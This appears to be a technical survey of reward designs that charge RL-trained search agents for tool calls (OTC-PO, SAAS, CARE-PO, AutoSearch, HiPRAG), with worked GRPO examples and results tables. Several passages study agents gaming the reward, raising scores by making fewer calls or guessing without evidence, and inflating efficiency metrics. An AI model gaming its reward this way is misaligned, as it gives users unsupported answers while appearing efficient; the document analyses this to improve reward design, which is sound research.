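Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n the number of searches, c the charge per search, and p the chance that a rollout with n searches gives the right answer. Designers use three forms of charge.

| Form of charge | Reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from every rollout | r − c·n | p − c·n |
| Subtracted from right rollouts only | r · (1 − c·n) | p · (1 − c·n) |
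| Multiplied with correctness | r · f(n) | p · f(n) |

In the last row, f(n) is a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the agent searches more.

Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, eight searches give a 0.3 chance of success on a hard question, and each search lowers the reward by 0.05. If the penalty applies to every rollout, the eight searches earn 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average. Guessing without searching is better, because it earns at least 0 even if the guess is always wrong. If the penalty applies only to correct rollouts, the same searches earn 0.3 · (1 − 0.4) = 0.18 on average, so searching is better unless a guess would be right more than 18% of the time.

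Lowering the charge to 0.01 per search leaves the eight searches with an average reward of 0.22, even when the charge applies to every rollout. But when every rollout on a question fails, the size of the charge no longer matters, because GRPO's group comparison rescales small differences. The table shows what would happen if all four rollouts in the earlier example were wrong.

| Rollout | Searches | Reward at 0.05 per search | Reward at 0.01 per search | Advantage in both cases |
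|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.27 |
| B | 2 | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.35 |
| D | 3 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| C | 6 | −0.30 | −0.06 | −1.50 |

The update trains the model to guess on the questions it can't yet answer. If the search charge applies only to correct rollouts, a group of four wrong rollouts gets zero reward for each and has no effect on training.

Ye and colleagues object that subtracting a penalty for each search from every rollout's reward doesn't guarantee that right rollouts score above wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and each search subtracts 0.05, a right answer after 21 searches scores −0.05, which is less than a wrong guess made without searching. Penalizing only right rollouts has the same problem if the penalty can grow without limit. Multiplying the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with each search but always stays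 above zero keeps right rollouts ahead of wrong ones.

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind StepSearch, added an efficiency reward to the answer reward. The model raised its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly. They report this in a footnote without figures, but their formula shows why it can happen. In the simpler of its two versions, the efficiency reward is 1 for no calls and 0.5 for four. An instant wrong answer would therefore earn 1, while four calls with a 0.3 chance of success would average 0.8. They switched to multiplying the two rewards.

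### A flat charge for searching at all

The simplest charge that depends on correctness comes from Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MMSearch-R1*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to answer questions about images. The model can look up the image itself or search for text, with at most two searches per question. A right answer scores 1 without a search and 0.9 with one or two. (A small format reward comes on top.)

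If the model would be right with probability p from memory and q after searching, searching raises its expected reward when 0.9·q > p. A model with a 50% chance of being right from memory therefore benefits from searching if that raises its chance above about 56%. Searches after the first add no further penalty, so the penalty affects whether the agent searches but not how long it continues.

Without the charge, the model soon used nearly all the searches it was allowed. The same happened when the team kept the charge but trained on an unbalanced set of questions. Their balanced set had about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that an earlier model had answered without one. The choice of questions matters because, if every correct rollout on a question has to search, they all receive the same charge and the model learns nothing about when not to search.

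After training with the charge and the balanced questions, the model used 67.1% of its allowed searches across five test sets and answered 54.6% of the questions correctly. The untrained model used 51.9% and answered 43.1% correctly, so training increased searching despite the charge. Most of the increase came on questions where more searching was desirable. The share of searches used rose from 62.0% to 88.5% on a test set built from recent news images, but only from 38.1% to 42.5% on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions.

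Wu and colleagues also tried stronger charges, lowering the factor from 0.9 in steps to 0.6. Excessive charges suppressed searching and reduced accuracy. With a factor of 0.6, a search would have to raise a model's chance of being right from 50% to 83% to be worthwhile, and a model whose chance was already above 60% could never gain from searching.

### Charging relative to the shortest right answer

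A flat charge can't restrain an agent that searches ten times when two would do. Wang and colleagues designed a method called OTC-PO to do this without a fixed budget for every question. They assume that each question has a minimum number of calls with which a given model can answer it. They estimate this minimum, n, by the fewest calls in any right rollout on the question so far. A rollout with m calls then earns

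R = r · sin(π·m / (m + n)) if n is above 0

R = r · cos(π·m / (2m + c)) if n is 0

where c is a constant that they set to the maximum number of turns, 4 in the search experiments. (The sine formula is a simplified but equivalent version of the published one.) A smaller c makes the charge steeper. The factor equals 1 when m = n and falls as the agent makes more calls.

In the example group, B is the correct rollout with the fewest searches, so n = 2. B earns 1, C earns 0.71 for its six searches, and the wrong rollouts earn 0. If the model later answers the same question correctly with one search, or with none by a lucky guess, the target n drops and rollouts like B and C earn less.

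| Calls in a right rollout | Target of 2 | Target of 1 | Target of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The target never rises, because the team carries the minimum over from one pass through the training questions to the next, which they found more stable than using the current group's minimum. The PPO version of OTC-PO has no group of rollouts to compare, so it always uses the cosine formula, as if the target were zero.

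Wang and colleagues trained their agents on the same question sets as Search-R1 and compared them with Search-R1 agents that they also trained. The table shows the change from Search-R1 to OTC-PO for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Question set | Calls, PPO | Exact match, PPO | Calls, GRPO | Exact match, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3.28 → 1.04 | 44.9% → 44.6% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% |
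| HotpotQA | 3.74 → 1.46 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 2.11 → 1.01 | 34.1% → 36.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 4.12 → 1.87 | 32.6% → 36.3% | 2.52 → 0.94 | 34.0% → 31.1% |
| MuSiQue | 4.29 → 1.94 | 13.5% → 15.2% | 2.62 → 1.22 | 13.0% → 13.0% |
| Bamboogle | 3.64 → 1.83 | 37.5% → 39.1% | 1.86 → 0.78 | 20.3% → 25.0% |

The PPO results are the best evidence for a charge per search. The OTC-PO agent made less than half as many calls as the Search-R1 agent, and accuracy stayed level or rose. But the Search-R1 agent trained with PPO was unusually wasteful, making more than three searches for single-fact questions, so many of its calls could be cut. The paper's headline reduction of 68.3% comes from this comparison. Some of the reduction may also come from the prompt, which told the OTC-PO agent to make every search count.

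The GRPO version cut calls further. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it averaged less than one call per question, although the questions usually need two or more facts, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The model must have supplied many of the facts from memory. It gained accuracy on Bamboogle with even fewer calls, but that comparison is doubtful because the paper gives the same Search-R1 figures for the 3-billion-parameter model.

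With the smaller model, the PPO version of the charge reduced accuracy from 40.3% to 35.5% on Natural Questions and from 27.9% to 26.0% on HotpotQA. This may be because smaller models make fewer redundant calls, which leaves less to cut without hurting performance. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which tests another charge on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, suggests this explanation. Under GRPO, however, the smaller OTC-PO agent was more accurate than Search-R1 on all seven question sets. Wang and colleagues report that their charge substantially delayed GRPO's early collapse, so this gain may come from steadier training rather than better searching.

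An agent can also stop too early on some questions while its average accuracy stays stable. On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter PPO agent was right where Search-R1 was wrong on 8.6% of questions, and wrong where Search-R1 was right on 8.7%. Two ordinary training runs would also disagree on some questions, so not all of these losses are due to the charge.

Failed rollouts lose their protection if the designer adds a format reward before multiplying. Under the cosine formula, a wrong answer in the right format then earns more with fewer calls. With a format reward of 0.2, a wrong guess without a search earns 0.2 and a wrong answer after four searches earns 0.1. Wang and colleagues consider this acceptable because a failure with fewer calls is less wasteful. But in a group where every rollout fails, the rewards again differ only by the number of calls, so GRPO favors guessing without a search,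 as it does under an unconditional charge.

### A bonus for the shortest right answer

Song and colleagues had used a bonus to get their R1-Searcher agent to start searching. For its successor, R1-Searcher++, they added a bonus for searching less. A right answer earns 1, and a right rollout with the fewest searches in its group also earns

R_group = min(2σ², η)

where σ is the standard deviation of the number of searches among right rollouts on the question, and η is a cap.

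In the example, the correct rollouts have two and six searches, so σ = 2. B qualifies for a bonus of 8, which the cap reduces to η, while C gets none. The bonus is larger when the number of searches varies more among the correct rollouts. When they all make the same number of searches, σ is zero and there is no bonus.

Unlike OTC-PO, this bonus treats all correct rollouts except the shortest the same, whether they make one extra search or ten. As in OTC-PO, the search target can fall to zero if the model guesses correctly.

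The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 800 examples that combined memory and searching. During reinforcement learning, they also trained it on rewritten solutions that contained the retrieved facts but no search, so that it would remember those facts. They tested it alongside R1-Searcher and Search-R1 on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

| Agent | Searches per question | Accuracy (GPT-4o-mini as judge) | Average F1 |
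|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 3.42 | 48.6% | 47.1% |
| R1-Searcher | 2.30 | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| R1-Searcher++ | 1.61 | 55.2% | 53.7% |

(The F1 figures are plain averages over the four sets. The paper prints lower averages that don't match its own results for each set, but they put the agents in the same order.)

R1-Searcher++ made 30% fewer searches than its predecessor. It was 2.3 points higher on the judge's scoring and 0.8 points lower on F1, so its accuracy was probably about the same. It is less clear how much of the reduction in searches comes from the bonus, but an ablation on two of the sets helps answer this.

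| Agent | Searches, Bamboogle | Accuracy, Bamboogle | Searches, MuSiQue | Accuracy, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 2.17 | 54.4% | 2.61 | 31.4% |
| R1-Searcher++ without the bonus | 1.91 | 56.8% | 2.37 | 32.4% |
| R1-Searcher++ | 1.74 | 59.2% | 2.06 | 32.8% |
| R1-Searcher++ after imitation only | 0.94 | 45.6% | 1.03 | 19.4% |

The bonus modestly reduced the number of searches, by 9% on Bamboogle and 13% on MuSiQue, with no visible loss of accuracy. That reduction is roughly half of the total reduction over R1-Searcher, and the rest must come from the other changes. Accuracy was slightly higher with the bonus, but only by three questions on Bamboogle and two on MuSiQue.

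After imitation training, R1-Searcher++ searched only about once per question. During reinforcement learning, the number of searches dipped slightly, then rose and leveled off. The bonus therefore limited an increase in searching, which may be safer than making an agent that already depends on searching do less of it.

When Song and colleagues connected the agents to live web search, which the agents had not used in training, the saving nearly disappeared. On Bamboogle, R1-Searcher++ made 1.70 searches per question and R1-Searcher made 1.72.

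### OTC-PO in other hands

Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO as a baseline for their method, CARE-PO. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and tested them with live web search and the other tools from their GAIA diagnosis. The table compares the models before and after OTC-PO training.

| Question set | Model size (billions of parameters) | Calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 4 | 8.27 → 4.14 | 27.5% → 28.1% |
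| GAIA | 9 | 8.26 → 5.01 | 40.2% → 40.6% |
| GAIA | 27 | 10.66 → 5.57 | 51.3% → 52.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 4 | 3.09 → 1.51 | 66.0% → 52.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 9 | 5.64 → 2.24 | 75.8% → 70.6% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27 | 6.78 → 2.11 | 80.2% → 66.8% |
| HotpotQA | 4 | 2.89 → 0.77 | 45.2% → 30.6% |
| MuSiQue | 4 | 6.22 → 1.11 | 21.4% → 15.6% |
| Bamboogle | 4 | 2.19 → about 0.5 | 47.2% → 33.6% |

On GAIA, OTC-PO cut calls by 39% to 50% with essentially no change in the success rate. This fits the team's earlier finding that most calls on GAIA could be removed. The 9-billion-parameter model also processed 49% less text per question, a similarly large saving in computation.

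The smallest model lost 6 to 15 points on every multi-hop question set. Ye and colleagues explain that most of these questions need only two hops, so training soon runs out of redundant calls to remove and starts cutting necessary ones. But on HotpotQA, the 9-billion-parameter model went from 4.87 calls to 1.59 and lost only about half a point.

Some of these losses could come from the reinforcement learning itself and not from the charge, because Ye and colleagues compared OTC-PO with untrained models. Wang and colleagues instead compared it with an agent trained on the answer reward alone. Ye and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but they report good results for OTC-PO on GAIA too, which makes it less likely that they implemented it badly.

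Other reports are mixed, and none of them concerns web search. *ToolSciVer* (2026) uses an OTC efficiency term to train a model that checks scientific claims with tools for reading charts and documents. The term reduced tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two test sets. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method for mathematics, says that OTC consistently loses accuracy and cites a 14.2% drop in exact match. That figure is probably not independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues' own paper reports a fall from 23.3% to 20.0% on a mathematics competition, a relative drop of 14.2% that amounts to one problem out of 30.

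### How the number of calls falls to zero

At 27 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues' OTC-PO agent eventually stopped using its tools. After step 300, it averaged 0.01 calls per rollout. It stopped again in a longer run of 1,000 steps, and its success rate on the training questions fell as well. The two smaller models did not collapse. (The results in the table for the largest model come from a version saved before the collapse.)

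A charge that applies only to right answers has no obvious reason to make the agent stop searching too early. Suppose the model is right 5% of the time from memory and 70% of the time after one search. With a target of one call, searching earns 0.70 on average. If a lucky guess lowers the target to zero, the charge cuts the reward for a right answer after one search to 0.87. Searching then earns 0.87 · 0.70 = 0.61 on average, still far more than the 0.05 from guessing. On questions like this, the reward always favors searching.

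The problem starts with questions the model can often answer from memory. If it is right 65% of the time without a search and 70% with one, searching earns an average reward of 0.61 once the target falls to zero searches, less than the 0.65 for guessing. The target moves with the policy, so each shorter correct rollout makes the usual amount of searching look wasteful. A penalty of a few hundredths per search would instead stay the same throughout training.

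GRPO adds to the pressure to search less because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of rewards in the group. Suppose all four rollouts on a question are correct, and three of them search once and get a reward of 0.87, while the fourth doesn't search and gets 1. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, and these advantages would be the same with a smaller penalty per search. The model uses the same weights for every question, so learning to skip searches on easy questions can also make it search less on hard ones.

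Once the agent rarely searches, it is stuck in the same way as Song and colleagues' Llama model. Training can't reinforce searching in a group of rollouts that contains no searches, though it can still reinforce lucky guesses. At 0.01 searches per rollout, at most 8% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a search, and training could favor that search only if it led to a right answer.

The same tendency appears in milder form in Wang and colleagues' results. Under GRPO, their 7-billion-parameter agent made 0.43 calls per TriviaQA question, while the 3-billion-parameter agent made 1.05. A larger model stores more facts, so it answers more questions correctly without searching, and its call targets fall further.

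This explanation follows from the formulas and fits the training curves, but no experiment has tested it on its own. Ye and colleagues trained the largest model with a higher learning rate than the smaller ones, which could also have made it less stable. Their own method didn't collapse at that rate, so the rate alone isn't enough to cause the failure. They also describe OTC-PO's target as the minimum in the current group, while Wang and colleagues got their main GRPO results with a minimum carried over between passes. The carried-over version was more stable in Wang and colleagues' tests, but in principle it is more vulnerable to lucky guesses, because a target that reaches zero can never rise again.

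### Spotting premature stopping in a training log

The average reward is a poor warning sign of early stopping because it can rise when the agent saves calls on easy questions and gives up on hard ones. Three other measurements are more useful.

| Measurement | If the agent cuts only waste | If the agent stops too early |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per rollout | The longest rollouts get shorter | More and more rollouts make no calls |
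| Accuracy by number of hops | It holds at every length | It falls first on questions with three or four hops |
| Answers without evidence | They stay rare or are mostly right | More wrong answers lack the needed facts in the retrieved text |

The distribution of calls per rollout matters more than the average, because an average of one search could mean that every rollout searches once or that half search twice and half don't search. It also helps to log how much the number of calls varies within a group, since a charge per search can't favor one rollout over another when all of them make the same number of calls. Ye and colleagues' runs with their own reward did not collapse, and near the end of training, 0.3% to 2.2% of their rollouts made no calls.

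Measuring accuracy separately for each number of hops reveals losses that don't show up in the average. For example, if a fifth of the questions need four hops and the rest need two, a 6-point drop on the four-hop questions and a 2-point gain on the two-hop ones would raise the average by 0.4 points. MuSiQue suits this check better than HotpotQA because the number of hops varies more across MuSiQue's questions.

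A simple way to start checking for answers given without evidence is to sort answers into four groups by whether they are right and whether the model searched, as Wu and colleagues do in their analysis of MMSearch-R1. The charge should increase the share of right answers given without a search. If the share of wrong answers given without a search grows, that suggests the charge is too high.

That method misses agents that search once and then guess. Ye and colleagues measure evidence more directly, using a checklist of two or three facts for each training task. Another model checks whether each fact appears anywhere in the tool results. If fewer of the facts appear but accuracy holds, the agent is relying more on memory. If accuracy falls too, the agent is probably stopping too early.

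Song and colleagues found that R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.41 searches on questions it answered correctly and 1.78 on those it got wrong. If the agent failed mainly because it stopped too early, it would more likely have searched less on the questions it got wrong.

Scores that combine accuracy and calls can hide the fact that an agent stops searching too early. Wang and colleagues measure "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. An agent with 45% accuracy and one call per question scores 0.45, while one with 20% accuracy and 0.1 calls per question scores 2. Ye and colleagues multiply the success rate by the unused share of the call limit, which is harder to inflate by making fewer calls. Even so, their smallest model scored 0.147 on MuSiQue both before and after OTC-PO, although its success rate fell from 21.4% to 15.6%.

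## Should the price of a search depend on the question?

A single penalty per search has to work for questions the model can answer from memory and for questions that need five searches. At a penalty of 0.05 per search, the eight searches in the earlier example reduce the reward by 0.4 for a 0.3 chance of success, so the agent does better to guess.

A penalty of 0.02 per search would leave those eight searches worthwhile, but it barely discourages needless searches on an easy question. Suppose three of four rollouts on the easy question are right, one without searching and two with a single needless search each, while the fourth guesses wrongly without searching. The advantages of the right rollouts then differ by only about 0.05, while right and wrong rollouts differ by about 2.3. When all four are right, the penalty is the only source of differences in reward, and GRPO's normalization scales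 those differences up to full-sized advantages. The effect of a flat penalty therefore also depends heavily on whether any rollout in the group is wrong.

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) made Qwen models search a fixed number of times before answering, to measure how much the necessary number of searches varies. On Natural Questions, a 14-billion-parameter model came close to its best accuracy after one search. On Bamboogle, its accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. The necessary number also depends on the model. On Bamboogle, a 7-billion-parameter model peaked at two searches, and a 3-billion-parameter model was still improving at the largest number tested.

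Whether a question needs a search also changes during training. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that their model could answer 12.7% of questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. When they trained with a fixed penalty on searches, the number of searches fell sharply, accuracy stayed below that of an agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250.

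### Testing whether a question needs a search

SAAS makes eight attempts at each training question, four with the search tool and four without it. If at least two of the four attempts without the tool are right, SAAS classifies the question as answerable from memory. If none of them is right but at least one attempt with the tool is, it classifies the question as needing search. Otherwise, it treats the question as undetermined. DeepDiver's bonus used a similar comparison, but it relied on some attempts happening not to search.

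The reward is

R = F1 + [F1 = 1] · R_search

where the bracket equals 1 for a fully right answer and 0 otherwise, and

R_search = −0.05 · N if the question is answerable from memory

R_search = −0.05 · max(0, N − N_min) if it needs searching

R_search = 0 if its status is undetermined

N is the number of searches in the rollout, and N_min is the fewest searches in any right rollout that had the tool.

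Suppose the question in the example group needs searching. Then N_min is 2, because B has the fewest searches among the right rollouts. B pays nothing and earns 1, while C pays for four extra searches and earns 1 − 0.05 · 4 = 0.80. If the question were answerable from memory, B would earn 0.90 and C 0.70. (SAAS allows at most five searches, so C would have had to stop one search earlier.)

Unlike OTC-PO, SAAS recalculates the minimum each time, so one lucky guess doesn't permanently lower the target. Tang and colleagues also train with the answer reward alone until accuracy on held-out questions stops improving, before adding the penalty. The table shows the change from an agent trained only on the answer reward to one trained with SAAS, averaged over seven question sets.

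| Model | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.26 → 1.13 | 46.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.94 → 0.97 | 50.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 → 1.25 | 53.6% → 52.8% |

The average drop in score is small, but for the 7-billion-parameter model it comes mostly from multi-hop questions. On TriviaQA, the model cut its average number of searches from 2.26 to 0.56 with no drop in score. It lost 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue. On HotpotQA, it averaged only 0.96 searches. This looks like premature stopping, which the question-dependent penalty was meant to prevent.

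The agent also still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory, while the agent without the search penalty searched on all of them.

Tang and colleagues tested parts of the method on the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Searches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.13 | 45.8% |
| Charge from the first step | 0.95 | 40.9% |
| Categories taken from the untrained model and kept fixed | 1.07 | 42.8% |
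| One right answer from memory is enough to count as answerable | 1.05 | 43.1% |

They also tried requiring three or four correct answers from memory. This should apply the full penalty to fewer questions and bring the agent closer to the one without a penalty, which scored 46.5%. Instead, accuracy fell to 43.7% and 43.0%, with about the same number of searches. Chance differences between training runs may therefore be as large as two or three points, which would make the loss from keeping the categories fixed hard to interpret. The five-point loss from penalizing searches too early is firmer evidence. None of these versions combines a delayed start with a fixed penalty, so part of SAAS's advantage over the fixed penalty may come from the delay.

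### A budget fixed before training

OTC-PO and SAAS both estimate the necessary number of searches from the agent's own rollouts, so their targets change as the agent does. In CARE-PO, Ye and colleagues take the target from solved examples instead. Each training question comes with a recorded successful attempt from MiroVerse, a public collection of research rollouts. A judge model cuts the recording down to the steps the answer depends on. The number of remaining steps becomes the question's reference budget, and the facts found in those steps become its evidence checklist. A separate prompt then checks whether an agent could finish within the budget.

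The reward multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor:

R = V · [1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ · (1 − u))]

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of the checklist that appears in the tool results. V is 1 for a right answer and b · coverage for a wrong one, with b at most 0.3. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the efficiency factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The reward is therefore at most 0.45 for a wrong rollout and always more than 0.5 for a right one.

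An effort tag in the prompt sets the steepness γ to 1.5 for "low" and 0.67 for "high", and γ is 1 without a tag. Near the budget, each additional call adds 2.25 times as much penalty with the "low" tag as with the "high" tag. Because training mixes the tags, a user can later choose either effort level in the same model by changing the prompt.

The table shows what right rollouts would earn if the example question had a budget of two calls.

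| Right rollout | u | Cheap mode | Thorough mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, all the evidence | 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| B: 2 calls, all the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 6 calls, all the evidence | 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| No calls, no evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lucky guess earns as much as B, because missing all the evidence lowers the reward as much as using the full search budget. A wrong guess without a search earns 0. If D's three searches found half the evidence, D would earn about 0.11 in the thorough mode even though its answer is wrong. When every rollout fails, this reward favors the ones that found evidence, whereas a flat search penalty favors the ones that didn't search.

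Ye and colleagues also add the recorded successful attempt to each group of eight rollouts. Its advantage is never allowed to be negative, so training can make the model more likely to imitate it but never less. The recording usually has many unnecessary calls and scores below the group's average, in which case it adds no gradient of its own. When most rollouts fail, it scores above average, and training moves the model back toward searching. The OTC-PO agent that collapsed had no such example. An agent of the same size trained with CARE-PO leveled off at about three calls per rollout in a run of 1,000 steps.

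### Where CARE-PO saved calls and where it lost accuracy

The table gives CARE-PO's results on GAIA, averaged over three runs. Each cell shows calls per question and the success rate.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Untrained | Cheap mode | Thorough mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.27, 27.5% | 5.01, 31.9% | 7.60, 31.9% |
| 9 | 8.26, 40.2% | 3.42, 39.8% | 4.44, 43.8% |
| 27 | 10.66, 51.3% | 5.20, 57.4% | 6.12, 54.7% |

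Five of the six combinations made fewer calls and had a higher success rate than the untrained model. The exception, the 9-billion-parameter model in cheap mode, made 59% fewer calls with nearly the same success rate. At 27 billion parameters, cheap mode used slightly fewer calls than OTC-PO, and its accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher. As with the OTC-PO results, some of the change from the untrained models may come from reinforcement learning in general.

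The tags reliably changed the number of calls, but the extra calls improved accuracy only for the mid-sized model. The smallest model made one and a half times as many calls in thorough mode but had the same success rate, and the largest did better in cheap mode.

For the 9-billion-parameter model, 58.5% of the reduction in calls came from fewer runs reaching the limit of 20 calls. In cheap mode, the share of runs that reached the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%, and their contribution to the average number of calls per question fell from 3.11 to 0.28. Runs at the limit had almost always failed, so much of the reduction came from ending hopeless runs sooner.

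Some of that reduction in calls may be possible without training with a search penalty. Runs that ended in three or more nearly identical calls accounted for 33% of the reduction, and ordinary software could detect and stop such loops. But the agent also made fewer calls when it succeeded, with a 57.5% drop on the 37 questions that both the untrained model and the cheap mode answered correctly in every run. The judge labeled 21% of all the eliminated calls as necessary.

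On the multi-hop sets, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy in both modes. Its success rate on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 75.8% to 63.2% in cheap mode and 70.4% in thorough mode. OTC-PO scored 70.6% at that size, so the fixed budget gave no advantage. It did give one at 27 billion parameters, where cheap mode kept the untrained model's success rate of about 80% on 2WikiMultihopQA with an average of 2.44 calls, while OTC-PO scored 66.8% with an average of 2.11.

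As with OTC-PO, two-hop questions left few searches to cut, and the middle-sized model cut the most. Over the four multi-hop sets, its low-search mode made 23% as many calls as the untrained model, compared with 35% for the largest model and 48% for the smallest. The reward may contribute to this, because it keeps increasing as calls fall below the budget. In the table for a budget of two, a right answer after one call gets a higher reward than B. SAAS, by contrast, stops penalizing searches once a rollout is down to the minimum, at least on questions that need searching.

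### Pricing each search separately

A budget for the whole question doesn't tell the agent which of its calls were superfluous. AutoSearch tries to find the point at which further searching stops helping. After every search in training, the model writes an interim answer from what it has found so far. The first search whose interim answer exactly matches the reference marks the sufficient depth, d. Leaving aside special cases at the end of a rollout, each search then earns

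0.4/d − 0.05 up to and including search d

−0.1 after search d

0.025 if no interim answer is ever right

If two searches are enough, B earns 0.15 for each, or 0.30 in total. C earns the same 0.30 for its first two searches but loses 0.40 for the other four. Unlike a comparison between rollouts, this works even if every correct rollout on the question contains the same four pointless searches. On questions the agent can't yet answer, it gives a small reward for continued searching. AutoSearch also rewards each search that raises the interim answer's F1 score above the previous best.

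Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the reward that depends on depth, keeping AutoSearch's other rewards in both versions. Averaged over six question sets, the reward cut searches from 3.28 to 1.36 per question, while exact match rose from 43.3% to 44.3%. On the multi-hop sets, accuracy rose by 2.8 points on HotpotQA and 1.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA but fell by 0.7 on Bamboogle. Among these methods, this is the cleanest test of adapting the search reward to the question, since only that reward changed. However, the agent trained without it searched more than three times even for single-fact questions, so there were many unnecessary searches to cut.

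*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from MMSearch-R1, makes the reward depend on the model's confidence in its search queries. This confidence is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in those queries. A right answer earns 1 if the model did not search or if its confidence is above 0.4. Every other rollout earns 0.

A 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent received further training with either this reward or the ordinary answer reward. Average exact match was 34.4% with the confidence rule and 30.9% with the ordinary reward. The share of unnecessary searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, while errors in steps where the agent relied on memory fell from 42.0% to 34.7%. The rule therefore seems to have done more to improve the agent's judgment about when to search than to reduce unnecessary searches. An untrained model rewarded this way never learned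 to search effectively.

Confidence in the wording of a query is a loose measure of whether the search is needed. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' example, the agent copied the question into the search box almost word for word, with a confidence of 0.99. The rule also penalizes long rollouts indirectly, because every extra query is another chance to fall below the threshold. If each query independently had a 90% chance of passing, B's two searches would both pass 81% of the time, but C's six would all pass 53% of the time.

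The same group made a more direct check in a later system. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, make the model divide its work into steps that either search or rely on memory. For each search, the model also answers the query without the tool. If a judge model finds that this answer means the same as the conclusion the agent drew from its search, the search counts as unnecessary. Another judge checks each step that relied on memory and marks it as a missed search if it contains a mistake. A right answer in the correct format earns

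R = 1 + 0.4 · (good steps / all steps)

Wrong answers get no such bonus. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GRPO, the bonus raised average accuracy from 61.2% to 67.2%. Unnecessary searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of all searches, and mistakes in memory steps fell from 43.3% to 32.6%. The paper's headline reduction, from over 27% to 2.3%, comes from comparing HiPRAG with an older measurement of Search-R1 that used a different test.

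An ablation shows which half of the check matters more.

| Reward for a 3-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | Unnecessary searches | Mistakes in memory steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Checks unnecessary searches only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Checks missed searches only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Checks both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Nearly all of the accuracy gain comes from checking for missed searches. Discouraging unnecessary searches without this check made the agent search too little. A penalty on searching can't replace the check, because the agent would learn only which searches to skip, even if the penalty were perfectly chosen.

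Comparisons of these methods within a single study are more trustworthy than rankings across studies, because published scores for the same method differ too much. For a 3-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent, Wu and colleagues report up to 65.4% accuracy, Tang and colleagues 43.6%, and Sun and colleagues 13.1% at best. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Wu and colleagues accept any response that contains the reference answer, Tang and colleagues use GPT-4 as a judge, and Sun and colleagues require an exact match.

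### What the estimates cost and how they fail

All five methods need reference answers, and each adds some work of its own.

| Method | Extra work in training |
|---|---|
| SAAS | Half of all rollouts run without the search tool |
| CARE-PO | A judge prepares every question in advance and checks the evidence in every rollout |
| AutoSearch | The model writes an interim answer after every search |
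| Search Wisely | Almost none, since the model already computes the probabilities |
| HiPRAG | The model answers every query again, and a judge checks every step |

Lucky guesses are the main weakness of estimates based on the agent's own attempts. Suppose the model guesses the right answer to a question 30% of the time. In four attempts without the tool, it has a 35% chance of being right at least twice, in which case SAAS penalizes every search on that question. For a yes-or-no question that the model can only guess at random, the chance is 69%. Even when a question counts as needing searches, one of the rollouts with the tool may guess correctly without using it. N_min is then zero, and every search is penalized as much as on an easy question.

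AutoSearch has the same problem within a single rollout. If an interim answer is right by luck, every later search counts as waste, including one that would have confirmed the answer. The agent cannot see the reference answer when it decides whether to continue, so this penalty discourages sensible checking.

Success with few searches can also reflect the question more than the agent. *SearchMaster* (2026) trains a single model to both write questions and solve them. It treats success with few searches as a sign that a question has a shortcut, and lowers the reward for writing that question. Filtering out such questions would protect SAAS and AutoSearch from lucky guesses better than adjusting the search penalty after each one.

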